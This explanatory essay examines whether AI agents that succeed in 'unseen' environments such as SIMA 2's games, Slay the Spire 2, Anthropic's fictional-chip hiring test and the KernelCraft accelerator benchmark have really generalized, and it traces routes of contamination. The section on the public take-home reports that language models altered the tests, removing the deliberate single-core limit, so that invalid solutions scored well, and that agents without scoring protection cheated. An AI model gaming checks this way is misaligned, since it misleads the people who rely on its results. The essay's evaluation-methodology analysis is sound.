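# Testing whether AI agents that succeed in "unseen" environments have really generalized

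## What it means for an environment to be unseen

An AI agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action through some tool, sees the result and chooses the next action. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and gets feedback from, such as a video game, a codebase or a chip simulator. Developers train agents in a limited set of environments and people use them in others, so it matters whether agents generalize, which means performing well on cases that differ from those in training. The usual evidence is a test in an environment the agent has not "seen", but that word can describe several situations that support quite different conclusions.

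Several of them occur together in the tests of SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's game-playing agent. The agent receives the screen image and controls the keyboard and mouse, as a human player would. The SIMA Team (2025) trained it on three research environments and seven commercial games, then tested it in ASKA, Minecraft, The Gunk, and worlds that another DeepMind model, Genie 3, generated on the spot. *SIMA 2* reports "robust generalization to previously unseen environments".

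The team kept ASKA, a Viking survival game, out of the gameplay training, but one of the training games, Valheim, is also a Viking survival game. The team also picked ASKA because it was recent and so ought to be new to Gemini, the language model inside the agent. That reasoning looks weak. ASKA went on sale in unfinished form in June 2024. TechCrunch's report *Google's SIMA 2 agent uses Gemini to reason and act* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google's documentation page for *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, the date after which the model's training data contains little or nothing. Gemini's training text could therefore include seven months of reviews, guides and forum posts about ASKA.

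The other three settings were new in other ways. The agent had no gameplay training in Minecraft, but people have written a lot about that game, and the team chose it partly to test how much Gemini's knowledge of it would help the agent play. The Gunk has a handheld suction tool unlike anything in the training games. A person instructed the agent through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game, and the agent worked out from the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" that it had to hold down a mouse button. The Genie 3 worlds did not exist before the test, so no training data could include scenes from them. However, they showed ordinary landscapes and streets, and the agent mostly had to find its way to things.

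SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, compared with two for its predecessor. People who had played other video games but never these succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample in ASKA. The team judged the agent to be approaching that level, but warned against a direct comparison. So some ability carried over to the new games. But the agent had practised in similar games and also had Gemini's general knowledge. The practice mattered a great deal, since without it Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded only 3.2% of the time in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%. Google DeepMind (2025) captioned the results for ASKA and Minecraft as coming from games "never before seen during training". That is true of the gameplay training, but almost certainly false of Minecraft if "training" includes all the data used to train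 Gemini.

### Where an agent's knowledge comes from

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a huge body of text well. They then train it further on examples of good behaviour and through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. An environment that is absent from these later stages can still have appeared in the pretraining text. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model can still use what it picks up during a task from the prompt or the results of its actions, which is called in-context learning.

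An agent also has a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, and this can change its score substantially. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a public set of puzzle games when the harness discarded its private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of its history. The same model scored 38.3% with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarized the history. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together, and an environment is unseen only if it was new to both.

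Reports of success on "unseen" environments use the word for both held-out and out-of-distribution material. Developers deliberately keep held-out material from training or development so that the test is fair, but it may still closely resemble the rest. If someone collects a thousand coding tasks and sets aside a random hundred, those hundred are held-out but are the same kind of task as the others. Out-of-distribution material differs in kind from the training data.

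### A ladder of novelty

It helps to order such claims by how much the agent could have known beforehand, starting with the most.

1. A new task in a known environment. SIMA 2's tests inside its training games began from saved game states that were missing from its training data, while the menus, maps and items were the ones it had trained with. Success here rules out little more than the replaying of recorded moves.
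2. A new environment of a known family. ASKA is an example, for an agent trained on Valheim. The menus and visuals are new, and gathering, crafting and fighting are not.
3. A new family with public documentation. The Gunk fits here. It follows a story, unlike the open-ended games in the training set, and it has a tool of its own, but reviews and walkthroughs had been online for years. The agent had no practice in anything like it and may still have had a description.
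4. A new family whose documentation appears only at test time. The agent must read the rules and apply them at once. A small example is the Necrobinder, a character in the 2026 card game Slay the Spire 2, whose rules reached the agent as text during play. The example is small because the rest of the game resembles an older one.
5. An environment with no documentation. In ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games in OpenAI's comparison, the agent gets neither the rules nor the goal and has to discover both by acting.

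A task on a higher rung is not necessarily harder. Untrained people can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, and walking to a landmark in a newly generated world is easy, while a new task in a familiar codebase can be too hard for an expert. Different parts of an environment can also be on different rungs. An environment may have familiar controls, documented rules and one entirely new mechanism, in which case it helps to know which part the agent's success depended on.

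### Routes of contamination

Contamination is any route by which information about a test reaches the agent and raises its score without improving the ability being tested. There are at least six such routes, and a precaution against one often doesn't block another.

The clearest case of an environment that isn't unseen is one whose solution the agent memorized in training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in that data. The Olmo developers had tried to filter out test material but missed these questions. They have since fixed the error.

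Mass-produced lookalike tasks are harder to notice because the training data need not contain any actual test question. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for what they call semantic duplicates, which are training items worded differently from a test item but with the same core logic, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming competition site CodeForces. To measure the effect, they split several benchmarks in half, trained models on duplicates of one half and tested them on both. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, about four items in 10,000, accuracy on the held-out MuSR items still rose by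 10 to 11 points.

Related benchmarks mostly did not improve, a pattern Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization. Part of this evidence is weak, because the benchmark they used as a comparison for MuSR was so hard for Olmo 3 that the model scored close to chance on it. The result on the held-out halves is stronger, and it is the one that matters for tests of agents, because keeping the exact test items secret does not help much if the developer can generate thousands of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how this could happen to the foundation's own earlier puzzles. A model writes new puzzles of the same type, solves them, checks the answers automatically, and trains on the successful reasoning. The foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as a sign that the puzzles were well represented in training data, because the model used their number-to-colour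 code correctly in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it.

Public documentation and similar architectures make the answer easier to find without containing it. A chip has an instruction set, the list of basic commands it can execute and their exact effects, and designers of new chips borrow heavily from old ones. An agent that has trained on many kernels (small low-level programs that each carry out one computation on a particular chip) for existing hardware has a large head start on a new chip that works similarly, even if nobody has published code for that chip.

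The last two routes open after training. An agent with web access may find a solution or walkthrough during the test, which a knowledge cutoff does not prevent. People who know the tasks may also build their understanding of them into the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to write harnesses around three of its public games, then ran them on the rest of the public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it. The foundation interprets this difference as evidence that hand-built strategies do not carry over to games their builders have not seen.

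### When prior knowledge counts against a result

Competent people also use two of these routes, documentation and similar systems, and this isn't considered cheating. An engineer who moves to an unfamiliar processor reads the manual, looks for the parts that resemble processors they know, and saves careful experiments for the rest. The people in DeepMind's comparison had played other video games and received written instructions on the basic mechanics. Without that experience and those instructions, their scores would presumably have been even lower.

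Prior knowledge can also mislead, so using it well is a skill in itself. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* describes how two Claude models, connected to the game in March 2026, refused new cards run after run to keep a small deck. Keeping a small deck is sensible late in the game but fatal near the start. The article suggests that the models took this advice from their training data without grasping when it applies.

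Whether a success is genuine depends on the claim it is meant to support. If the claim is that an agent can do useful work on a company's new chip, then knowledge of older chips is part of what the company is paying for, and only memorized or looked-up answers would invalidate the result. If the claim is that the agent can learn an unfamiliar system from its manual, knowledge of closely related systems is a confounder, because the agent might have succeeded without the manual. If the claim is that the agent can work out rules by experiment, a success doesn't support it when the rules were available to the agent in any form.

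François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, drew a related distinction in the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle situations that the system itself has not met. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. The second standard is stricter, because developers who know what is coming can give the system the knowledge it needs to handle cases it has not met. SIMA 2's gameplay training did not include ASKA, but the game was hardly new to the SIMA Team, who selected it and wrote its tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation applies the stricter standard on its official leaderboard, which lists only systems that nobody has specially prepared for its games.

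Chollet also graded generalization by breadth. Local generalization covers new cases of a single known task, as when an image classifier sorts new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalization covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations nobody anticipated. A car that could drive itself anywhere would have it. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The lowest rung of the ladder requires local generalization, while ARC-AGI-3 is intended to test extreme generalization.

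Behind both distinctions is Chollet's argument that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, since developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet defined intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring skills. In outline, a system's efficiency on one task is

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

where generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that does not follow from the best solution to the training situations, priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. The full definition weights this by the skill reached and averages it over a range of tasks. The terms rest on a measure of complexity that no one can compute exactly, so in practice the formula works as a list of things to ask about. Two agents with the same score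 in a new game have not shown the same thing if one of them trained on a thousand similar games.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to *On the Measure of Intelligence* written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts such efficiency as one sign of it. A test of generalization needs only that weaker claim. It must also separate having a skill from acquiring one, which a single score cannot do. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test that tries to do this by having models play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. As of July 2026, the group had seen little sign of learning from one game to the next.

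### A hard example: Slay the Spire 2

OpenAI's July 2026 post on harness settings includes a recording by Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beats a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2. According to the caption, the game came out after the model's knowledge cutoff.

The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives a cutoff of 16 February 2026, and the encyclopedia article *Slay the Spire II* says the game went on sale on 5 March, so the game does postdate the cutoff, but only by 17 days. Cutoffs are also less exact than a single date suggests. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* gives March 2026 but says that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's training data is unlikely to include a walkthrough of the finished game, and a memorized sequence of moves would be useless because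 the challenge is randomized.

The difficulty is that Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel. In both games the player climbs a tower, fights monsters by playing cards and adds cards to a deck. Three of the sequel's five characters come from the first game, which was released in 2019. Players have discussed its strategy for years. The review *40 hours into Slay the Spire 2* tells players of the first game that the basics will "click immediately". AI models have also learned a lot about the first game. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that Claude Opus 4.6 could write a mostly playable but somewhat broken text version of it, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten it.

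*Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* gives some idea of how much knowledge of the first game helps a model play the sequel. It passed the full state of the game to the models as text, including a description of every effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then Opus 4.6 played four games as the Necrobinder, one of the two new characters, and never got past the first of the game's three acts. The Necrobinder has a skeletal companion, Osty, that absorbs damage the player fails to block, and a starting card that hits harder the more health Osty has, so building up Osty helps with both defence and attack. The models could have worked this out from the text they received every turn, but they never built a correct world model of it, meaning an account of how the environment works that an agent can use to predict the effects of its actions. Opus then played the Ironclad, a character from the first game, and got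 deep into the second act. There it met a boss that isn't in the first game, which started a countdown. Opus didn't know what would happen when the countdown reached zero, so it waited to find out, and its character died.

This fits the idea that the models were relying on their knowledge of the first game, but the evidence comes from one person's evening of play. The Ironclad is a simpler character, and Sonnet, the weaker model, played only as the Necrobinder. The models date from early 2026, and others have since overtaken them. The design is more useful than the result, because it compares old and new rules within one game and one harness.

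By the time of Mollick's recording, an agent with web access could also have looked up the game in a public database, which by May listed 576 cards and 115 monsters. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the game to study agents' memory, drew on this database. Its harness gives the agent rules from such records, along with strategy guides for recurring situations. At the lowest difficulty, the agent won three games in ten without stored guides and six in ten with them. The developer puts the human win rate at that difficulty at 16%. Ten games per condition are too few to be sure that the guides made the difference, since a gap that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. But even a win with the guides shows only what a model can do with good advice about this particular game, not that it has learned the game.

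OpenAI's caption omits which character GPT-5.6 Sol played and whether it could search the web. If it won with the Ironclad, the run would be on the second rung of the ladder, a new environment of a known family. That would still be impressive, since most people lose the game. To show that it can learn new rules from text, the agent would have to win more than one run with the Necrobinder, with no web access and no guides in the harness.

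## Anthropic's hiring test on a fictional chip

To assess job applicants, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built a test around a chip that exists only as a computer program it wrote. Unlike Slay the Spire 2, the test has no famous predecessor. Tristan Hume, a lead on the company's performance optimization team, designed the test and all its replacements. His *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) describes how successive Claude models caught up with the applicants and what he tried in response.

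### The chip and the task

AI companies train and run their models on accelerators, which are chips built to do large amounts of arithmetic quickly. Hume's fictional accelerator resembles Google's TPU. Applicants receive a slow but correct program for the chip and rewrite it to finish in fewer clock cycles, the chip's basic units of time. A simulator counts the cycles, so the speed of the applicant's computer doesn't affect the count.

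Three features of the chip make this hard. First, the programmer has to manage its memory by hand. An ordinary processor automatically keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory, but on this chip the programmer decides what to copy there and when.

The chip can also carry out several instructions in each cycle, because it has separate units for arithmetic, loading and storing data, and controlling the order of the program. An ordinary processor works out which instructions can run together while the program is running, but on this chip they have to be grouped beforehand, as the kernel engineer trirpi explains in *anthropic performance takehome*. An instruction can't run in the same cycle as another whose result it needs, and a badly arranged program leaves most of the units idle.

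The chip also has vector operations, which apply the same calculation to eight numbers at once. According to *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), a write-up of one person's solution, each cycle has room for 12 arithmetic operations on single numbers, six on vectors, two loads, two stores and one control operation. The chip can therefore calculate far faster than it can fetch data.

The task is to send many numbers through a tree whose nodes each hold a value. At each step the program looks up the value at a number's current node, uses it in a calculation and moves the number down one of two branches. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the guide to a public leaderboard for the test, gives the size as 256 numbers and 16 rounds. Hume based the task on evaluating decision trees quickly, an old machine learning problem that only a few applicants had seen before.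 He avoided anything specific to modern neural networks because he wanted to hire people with good fundamentals who could learn the details on the job.

### How two versions fell to Claude

The first version, used from early 2024, gave applicants four hours and let them use AI tools. The chip then had several cores (separate processors that could share the work), and the starting program contained a bug to find. By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the four hours.

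Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and made it the starting point of the second version. He added new features to the chip, removed the extra cores, which Claude already handled well, and cut the time limit to two hours. This version lasted several months.

A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 then reached the pass mark in under an hour. It stopped there, concluding that the chip could not fetch data fast enough for any further improvement. Most people conclude the same, because the program must do 4,096 lookups (256 numbers over 16 rounds) and the chip can do only two loads per cycle. If every lookup needs its own load, the program needs at least 2,048 cycles.

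To get around this, the program has to avoid some of the loads. Hume doesn't reveal the trick he had in mind, but one possibility comes from the shape of the tree. All the numbers start at the top, where there is only one node, and after one step they are spread over only two. The program can load those few values once, keep them in fast memory and pick the right one for each number using arithmetic, which the chip can do plenty of.

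Hume told Opus 4.5 what cycle count was possible, but not how to reach it. After thinking for a while, it found the trick, and within two hours it had matched the best result any person had achieved in that time. That person had relied heavily on Claude 4. The hint makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the applicants, because knowing that a better score exists shows that the argument for the limit must be wrong.

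When Anthropic (2026) published a version of the test in January, it listed these results, all for the two-hour version, whose starting program took 18,532 cycles:

| Cycles | Model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | many hours in a harness that lets the model use much more computation |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | a casual session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | two hours in the harness |
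| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | many more than two hours in the harness |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | many hours in an improved harness |

The 1,790 cycles probably come from the session with the hint, since Anthropic describes both scores as about equal to the best human result in two hours. Opus 4's best result is just above the limit of 2,048 cycles and all the others are below it, so the later models must have found ways to avoid loads. The best human solution with unlimited time was "substantially better" than any of these, but Anthropic has kept the number secret.

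Opus 4.5 is very unlikely to have memorized a solution, because there was no public body of programs for this chip, although some code may have leaked from the more than 1,000 people who had taken the test by then. But Hume chose the chip's features because real accelerators have them, and engineers have been writing about vector operations, hand-managed memory and instruction packing for decades. The chip is closest to the second rung on the ladder of novelty, a new environment of a known family, although its exact instructions were new to the model, which had to read them during the test. The scores are good evidence that Opus 4.5 could apply known techniques to an unfamiliar machine, which is also what Anthropic hires people to do, but much weaker evidence that it could learn a machine that works in an unfamiliar way.

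A tie after two hours also partly reflects Claude's speed. Hume estimates that people spend half of that time reading and understanding the problem, while Claude works fast. In January 2026, the best people were still ahead of Claude when they had unlimited time.

### What happened once the test was public

The public version has the second version's instruction set and single core, but its starting program is slower, taking 147,734 cycles. Newer models soon passed Opus 4.5 on it. In March 2026, *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* gave the task to GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5.4 reached 1,523 cycles in about two hours and eventually 1,347. Claude Opus 4.6 continued from there and reached 1,280.

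*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng et al., 2026) provides the cleanest of the later results. It gave Opus 4.6 no internet access and let it decide what to try, when to test and what to write down. One agent reached 1,350 cycles, and four agents sharing their notes and code reached 1,103. Opus 4.6 was already in use within two months of the test's release, so its training data can't have included much discussion of the public version. Scores after that are harder to interpret. Paradigm lists 999 cycles for Claude Fable 5 in a single four-hour attempt, and warns that a repeat might give a different number. *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra take turns on the same code, and the pair reached 878 cycles in one selected 48-hour run. The leaderboard's best score at the time, 8 October, was 864.

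By then solutions had been public for months. The write-up explaining a 1,218-cycle solution dates from 9 February, and a newer model could have read it in training or found it on the web. The published list of scores also shows every agent that 1,363 cycles is possible, which is the kind of hint Opus 4.5 needed. So the test now measures how well agents optimize a known problem, and is a poor measure of how they handle a new one. No one outside Anthropic can tell whether 878 cycles beats the secret human record, and the leaderboard doesn't settle it because its rules allow AI help.

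Much of the difference between scores comes from the harness. In Qu and colleagues' comparison, Opus 4.6 got down to only 2,740 cycles inside OpenEvolve, a program that uses fixed rules to decide which earlier solution the model should modify next. In *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 reached 1,667 cycles in plain Codex and 1,138 in a harness where a second agent periodically revised the first one's instructions and tools. The plain agent found its best solution in the fourth of up to 100 rounds. Zhang and colleagues observe that coding agents often stop once progress gets difficult, even when the prompt encourages a long search. The writer of the March experiment had the same problem and had to keep typing "keep going". A poor score may therefore mean only that the agent stopped too early.

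A good score can also be misleading. On the first day after the release, Anthropic received several solutions below 1,300 cycles, but none was valid because a language model had altered the tests in each case to make the problem easier. In one typical case, a model writes a program that uses several cores, because the simulator's code supports them, but the program runs no faster. The model then changes the setting that limits the chip to one core, as if it were a bug, although Anthropic had chosen that setting on purpose. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents three times without the part of the harness that protected the scoring, and two of the runs ended in some form of cheating. Paradigm avoids the problem by using the submitted program only to generate instructions, which its own trusted copy of the simulator then runs. It uses nine sets of random inputs and counts the worst result.

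### A replacement that only looked new

Hume still needed a test for applicants. Some colleagues suggested banning AI, but he wanted people to be able to distinguish themselves with the tools they would have on the job. His first idea was to use one of the harder problems he had solved at Anthropic, transposing data on a TPU without causing bank conflicts.

Transposing a table of numbers turns its rows into columns. Fast memory on such chips is split into several banks, each able to handle only a limited number of requests at a time. If a program requests many numbers from the same bank at once, the requests have to queue, which is called a bank conflict. Transposing easily causes bank conflicts because a layout that spreads each row across the banks can put a whole column in one bank.

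Hume turned this into a simpler problem on a simulated chip, with Claude writing most of the code in less than a day. Opus 4.5 then solved it in a way he hadn't thought of, by rewriting the whole program to work on the data in their original orientation. This would have been impossible in the real case, so Hume changed the problem to rule it out. Opus 4.5 made some progress on the new version but missed the most efficient solution, and the test seemed ready. To be sure, he tried again with a setting that lets the model think for longer, and it solved the problem. It even showed knowledge of the standard tricks for avoiding bank conflicts.

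In hindsight, Hume thought he had picked the wrong problem. He had worked out his own solution from first principles, but engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with transposition and bank conflicts, so Claude had plenty of training data to draw on. This explanation is plausible, and Claude's familiarity with the tricks supports it, but it doesn't account for everything. Claude rewrote the program around the data in response to this particular problem, an approach Hume had missed despite knowing the subject well. It is impossible to tell from the outside whether the training data contained the same idea.

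The episode shows that a test's designer can misjudge what is new to a model. The problem was new to Hume when he first solved it, and the simulated chip was new to everyone, but that didn't make the solution new to Claude.

### Puzzles with a tiny instruction set

For his next attempt Hume wanted something "sufficiently out of distribution", even if it no longer resembled the job. He took the idea from the studio Zachtronics' programming games, which give the player very few commands and very little memory. In Shenzhen I/O, for example, the player divides a program between several chips that each hold about ten instructions and can store only one or two values. Good solutions often use the program's current position as extra memory, so that being at a certain line means a certain thing has happened.

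The new test consists of puzzles of this kind with their own very small instruction set, and applicants try to solve each one in as few instructions as possible. Hume wrote one medium-difficulty puzzle and gave it to Opus 4.5, which failed. He then wrote more, and had colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than he did check that people could still do better than Claude. These puzzles became the third version of the hiring test, and early scores matched the quality of applicants' previous work well.

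The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* says Claude fails at the puzzles "because they barely appear in its training data". That may be true, but Hume's results don't establish it. His colleagues succeeded, so the puzzles weren't impossibly hard, but several other explanations remain because the puzzles differ from the earlier test in more than their novelty.

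The earlier test came with a viewer that showed every instruction as the chip carried it out. For the puzzles, Hume deliberately provided only a check that a solution is valid, because he wanted to see whether applicants would build their own debugging tools. An agent that doesn't think to build them sees little of what its program is doing, and would have the same problem in a familiar instruction set. Also, almost any sensible change on the chip saves some cycles, and the agent sees the count fall, while a small puzzle may offer few such steps between a first solution and the best one.

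The choice of problem also introduces a selection effect, because Hume was looking for one that Claude couldn't solve and kept the first he found. The problem might be hard for Claude for many reasons, and its unusual instruction set is only the most visible one.

Opus 4.5 had also appeared to reach its limit twice before. A hint about the score got it past the memory bottleneck, and more thinking time got it past the revised transposition problem. Hume doesn't say how many attempts or how much thinking time it had on the puzzles, so it is hard to know whether its limit on them was any firmer.

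Even if novelty caused the failure, the result covers only one model at the start of 2026. No results for later models on these puzzles appear to be public, and Anthropic has good reason to keep the puzzles private. An earlier question of Hume's suggests that such puzzles may not stay hard for models for long. In 2023 he wrote a two-part interview question meant to depend more on problem-solving than on knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second.

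A better test of Hume's explanation would give a model the same puzzles in both the new instruction set and a common programming language restricted to equivalent commands, with the same debugger and thinking time for each. If the model failed only in the new instruction set, unfamiliarity would be the likely cause. If it failed in both, the difficulty would come from the reasoning the puzzles require or from the tight limits on memory and commands.

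## KernelCraft and KernelEvolve on chips with new instruction sets

Hume's puzzles do not show whether an unfamiliar instruction set is an obstacle in itself. *KernelCraft* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence because it sets similar tasks on several chips, some with instructions familiar to models. Its agents wrote kernels for three AI accelerators and an ordinary processor. According to the lay summary on the paper's conference page, the strongest agents produced correct kernels for instruction sets "they have never seen".

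### How KernelCraft works

The first accelerator, PLENA, is a research design with its own instruction set, and its kernels run in a simulator. AMD's NPU (neural processing unit) also has its own instruction set, but its kernels run on real hardware. The Coral NPU is Google's open design for small devices. It builds on RISC-V, a public instruction set that engineers have been writing about for more than a decade. The ordinary processor, BOOM, uses plain RISC-V.

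The agents write in assembly language, in which each line is a single instruction to the chip. They choose the instructions and decide where to put the data themselves, without a compiler. The prompt includes the chip's documentation, which covers the instructions, the memory layout and the sizes of the chip's units. It also includes advice on writing and debugging kernels for that chip.

The agent then has six tools, which save its code, check the syntax, run the kernel, compare the kernel's output with the correct output, count the instructions by type, and search the documentation. None gives access to the web.

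In a published run on PLENA, the agent wrote, simulated and repaired a kernel for attention, the calculation a language model uses to weigh the words of a text against one another. Its first program had 127 lines and passed the syntax check, but only 0.46% of the output was correct. The agent found enormous numbers and values that weren't numbers in the output, and suspected an overflow or a mistake in the memory addresses. It rewrote the program and kept testing until all the output was correct, then made the kernel 11.3% faster.

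There are 23 tasks for the accelerators, though not every chip supports all of them. Simple tasks are single operations such as matrix multiplication. Composite tasks combine several operations, as attention does, and end-to-end tasks are whole blocks of a neural network. Each task comes in five configurations, which mostly differ in the amount of data. The agent gets one run at each configuration, with at most 15, 20 or 25 rounds depending on the task's level. A run succeeds if the kernel's output matches a reference within a set tolerance.

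GPT-5.2 did best on all three accelerators:

| Tasks | PLENA | AMD NPU | Coral NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 37/50 | 16/60 | 34/60 |
| Composite | 19/40 | 3/35 | 1/10 |
| End-to-end | 0/10 | 0/15 | 0/5 |
| Total | 56/100 | 19/110 | 35/75 |

Gemini 3 Flash solved 35, 12 and 29 in the same order, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 12, 3 and 2, and DeepSeek R1 solved one on each chip. Gemini had the only end-to-end success, on Coral. Developers have since replaced all four models with much stronger ones, so the differences between chips and conditions are now more informative than the totals.

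Even those differences are uncertain. A chart of token use in the paper's appendix shows success counts for GPT-5.2 on PLENA that add up to only 38 out of 100. These counts presumably come from another batch of runs, and if so, the score can vary a lot between batches.

Success falls steeply from simple to end-to-end tasks, which shows that longer kernels are harder, but not that novelty makes them harder. A longer program has more places for a mistake on any chip, and the agent has only a few more rounds to find it. To separate the effects of length and novelty, someone would have to run the composite tasks on an accelerator the models know well.

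Some of the failures have little to do with hardware. DeepSeek R1 often used up its output budget on planning and never saved a program. In a smaller comparison, a chat version of GPT-5.2 scored zero because it typed its code into its reply instead of calling the tool that saves it. DeepSeek-V3.2 stopped after saving its first attempt without running it. Nie and colleagues point out that both DeepSeek models can write good kernels for NVIDIA's graphics processors, where the usual harnesses test the code automatically.

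### Why the fully custom chip scored highest

PLENA was the easiest chip, although it should have been among the hardest if novelty were the main obstacle. The mix of tasks doesn't explain this. On the ten simple tasks that all three chips support, GPT-5.2 solved 37 of 50 on PLENA, 27 on Coral and 16 on AMD's NPU.

Documentation is the most likely reason. PLENA's prompt is about 15,100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 5,500 for AMD and 5,300 for Coral. Most of the extra text describes the instructions. Nie and colleagues attribute AMD's low score partly to the documentation. Two of them, Nie and Wu, also helped design PLENA, so the team knew that chip first-hand and was well placed to explain it.

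But length can't be the whole explanation, because Coral did much better than AMD with a slightly shorter prompt. Coral had the advantage of RISC-V. AMD's advantage was a worked example of matrix multiplication, which the team added to the prompt because AMD's documentation was so thin. The other two accelerators did not get one in the main tests.

Many of the successes on AMD's NPU were on tasks close to that example. All four of Sonnet 4's and DeepSeek R1's successes were either matrix multiplication or the "linear" task, which is matrix multiplication followed by an addition. So were seven of GPT-5.2's 19. These runs used different amounts of data, so the agents may have had to adapt the example, but adapting a working program is much easier than writing one from a manual.

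The tests also differed in strictness. Coral handled only whole numbers, so its output had to be exact. On PLENA an output could be off by about 1%. On AMD's NPU the tolerance was about a thousand times tighter than PLENA's, because the team used the default from PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The matrices in AMD's tasks were also mostly larger. Some kernels that failed on AMD's NPU might have passed under PLENA's rules.

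The chips differ in so many ways that their ranking is almost no help in judging how much an unfamiliar instruction set lowers an agent's performance. The experiments that changed one thing at a time on a single chip are more useful.

### What changed when the team cut the documentation

The most direct of these experiments varied how much of the manual GPT-5.2 received. The shortest version listed only each instruction's syntax. A fuller one added usage examples and the time each instruction takes, and PLENA's full version also described exactly what each instruction does. Across four tasks on PLENA, successes rose from 5 of 20 with the shortest version to 12 with the fuller one and 15 with the full one. The fuller version also raised successes from 7 to 13 of 20 on Coral and from 4 to 8 on AMD's NPU.

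The gain on PLENA is probably too large to be chance, and almost all of it came from the harder tasks. With the shortest manual, the agent already solved four of five on a simple calculation that treats each number separately. It could probably guess a lot from instruction names such as V_EXP_V, which takes the exponential of a vector. It went from none of five to four on the linear task, which requires details that can't be guessed, such as how the chip steps through a matrix in memory.

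This is good evidence that the agent was learning about the chip from the text it was given. Removing only the description of memory from the prompt also reduced successes on two PLENA tasks from 5 of 10 to 2. Removing the documentation search tool reduced successes on four tasks from 11 of 20 to 4, even though the manual was still in the prompt. Looking up exact details while debugging seems to help.

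The advice in the prompt draws on the team's own experience with these chips. It includes skeleton programs, formulas for memory addresses, debugging checklists and lists of common mistakes. Coral's checklist, for example, notes that the register t7 doesn't exist. Without this advice, successes on two Coral tasks fell from 7 of 10 to none, and on two PLENA tasks from 7 to 4. By Chollet's stricter standard, which also counts what developers know, the benchmark is therefore an easier test than its new instruction sets suggest.

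GPT-5.2 did better on PLENA as well when it was given a worked example, a finished kernel for basic attention. It went from three successful runs out of five to four on one more elaborate form of attention, and from one to four on another. With five runs each, even the larger difference could easily be luck. Both tasks also include the calculation in the example, so any real gain would partly come from reusing its code. Gemini 3 Flash went from no successes in ten runs to one.

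The agent also needed to reason about what it read. When Nie and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's extended reasoning on four composite PLENA tasks, the model solved none of 20, compared with 13 of 20 with reasoning on. But without reasoning it also gave up sooner, after about 6 to 12 rounds on average instead of 18 or 19, so some of the difference may come from persistence, which also affected scores on Anthropic's fictional chip.

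### Instructions that the agent had to learn on the spot

One case study comes closer to a clean test of learning from documentation. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to write a PLENA kernel for choosing words in a diffusion language model, which fills in many words of a text at once. PLENA's original instructions are poorly suited to this task. Engineers had already designed better instructions for it, but the team left those out of the prompt.

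The agent searched the manual for a way to find the largest number in a list, found none, and concluded that the instruction set was inadequate. A person then asked it to propose additions, naming the missing operations, two of which the agent had already noticed itself. It suggested five additions, and one closely matched an instruction that the engineers had designed.

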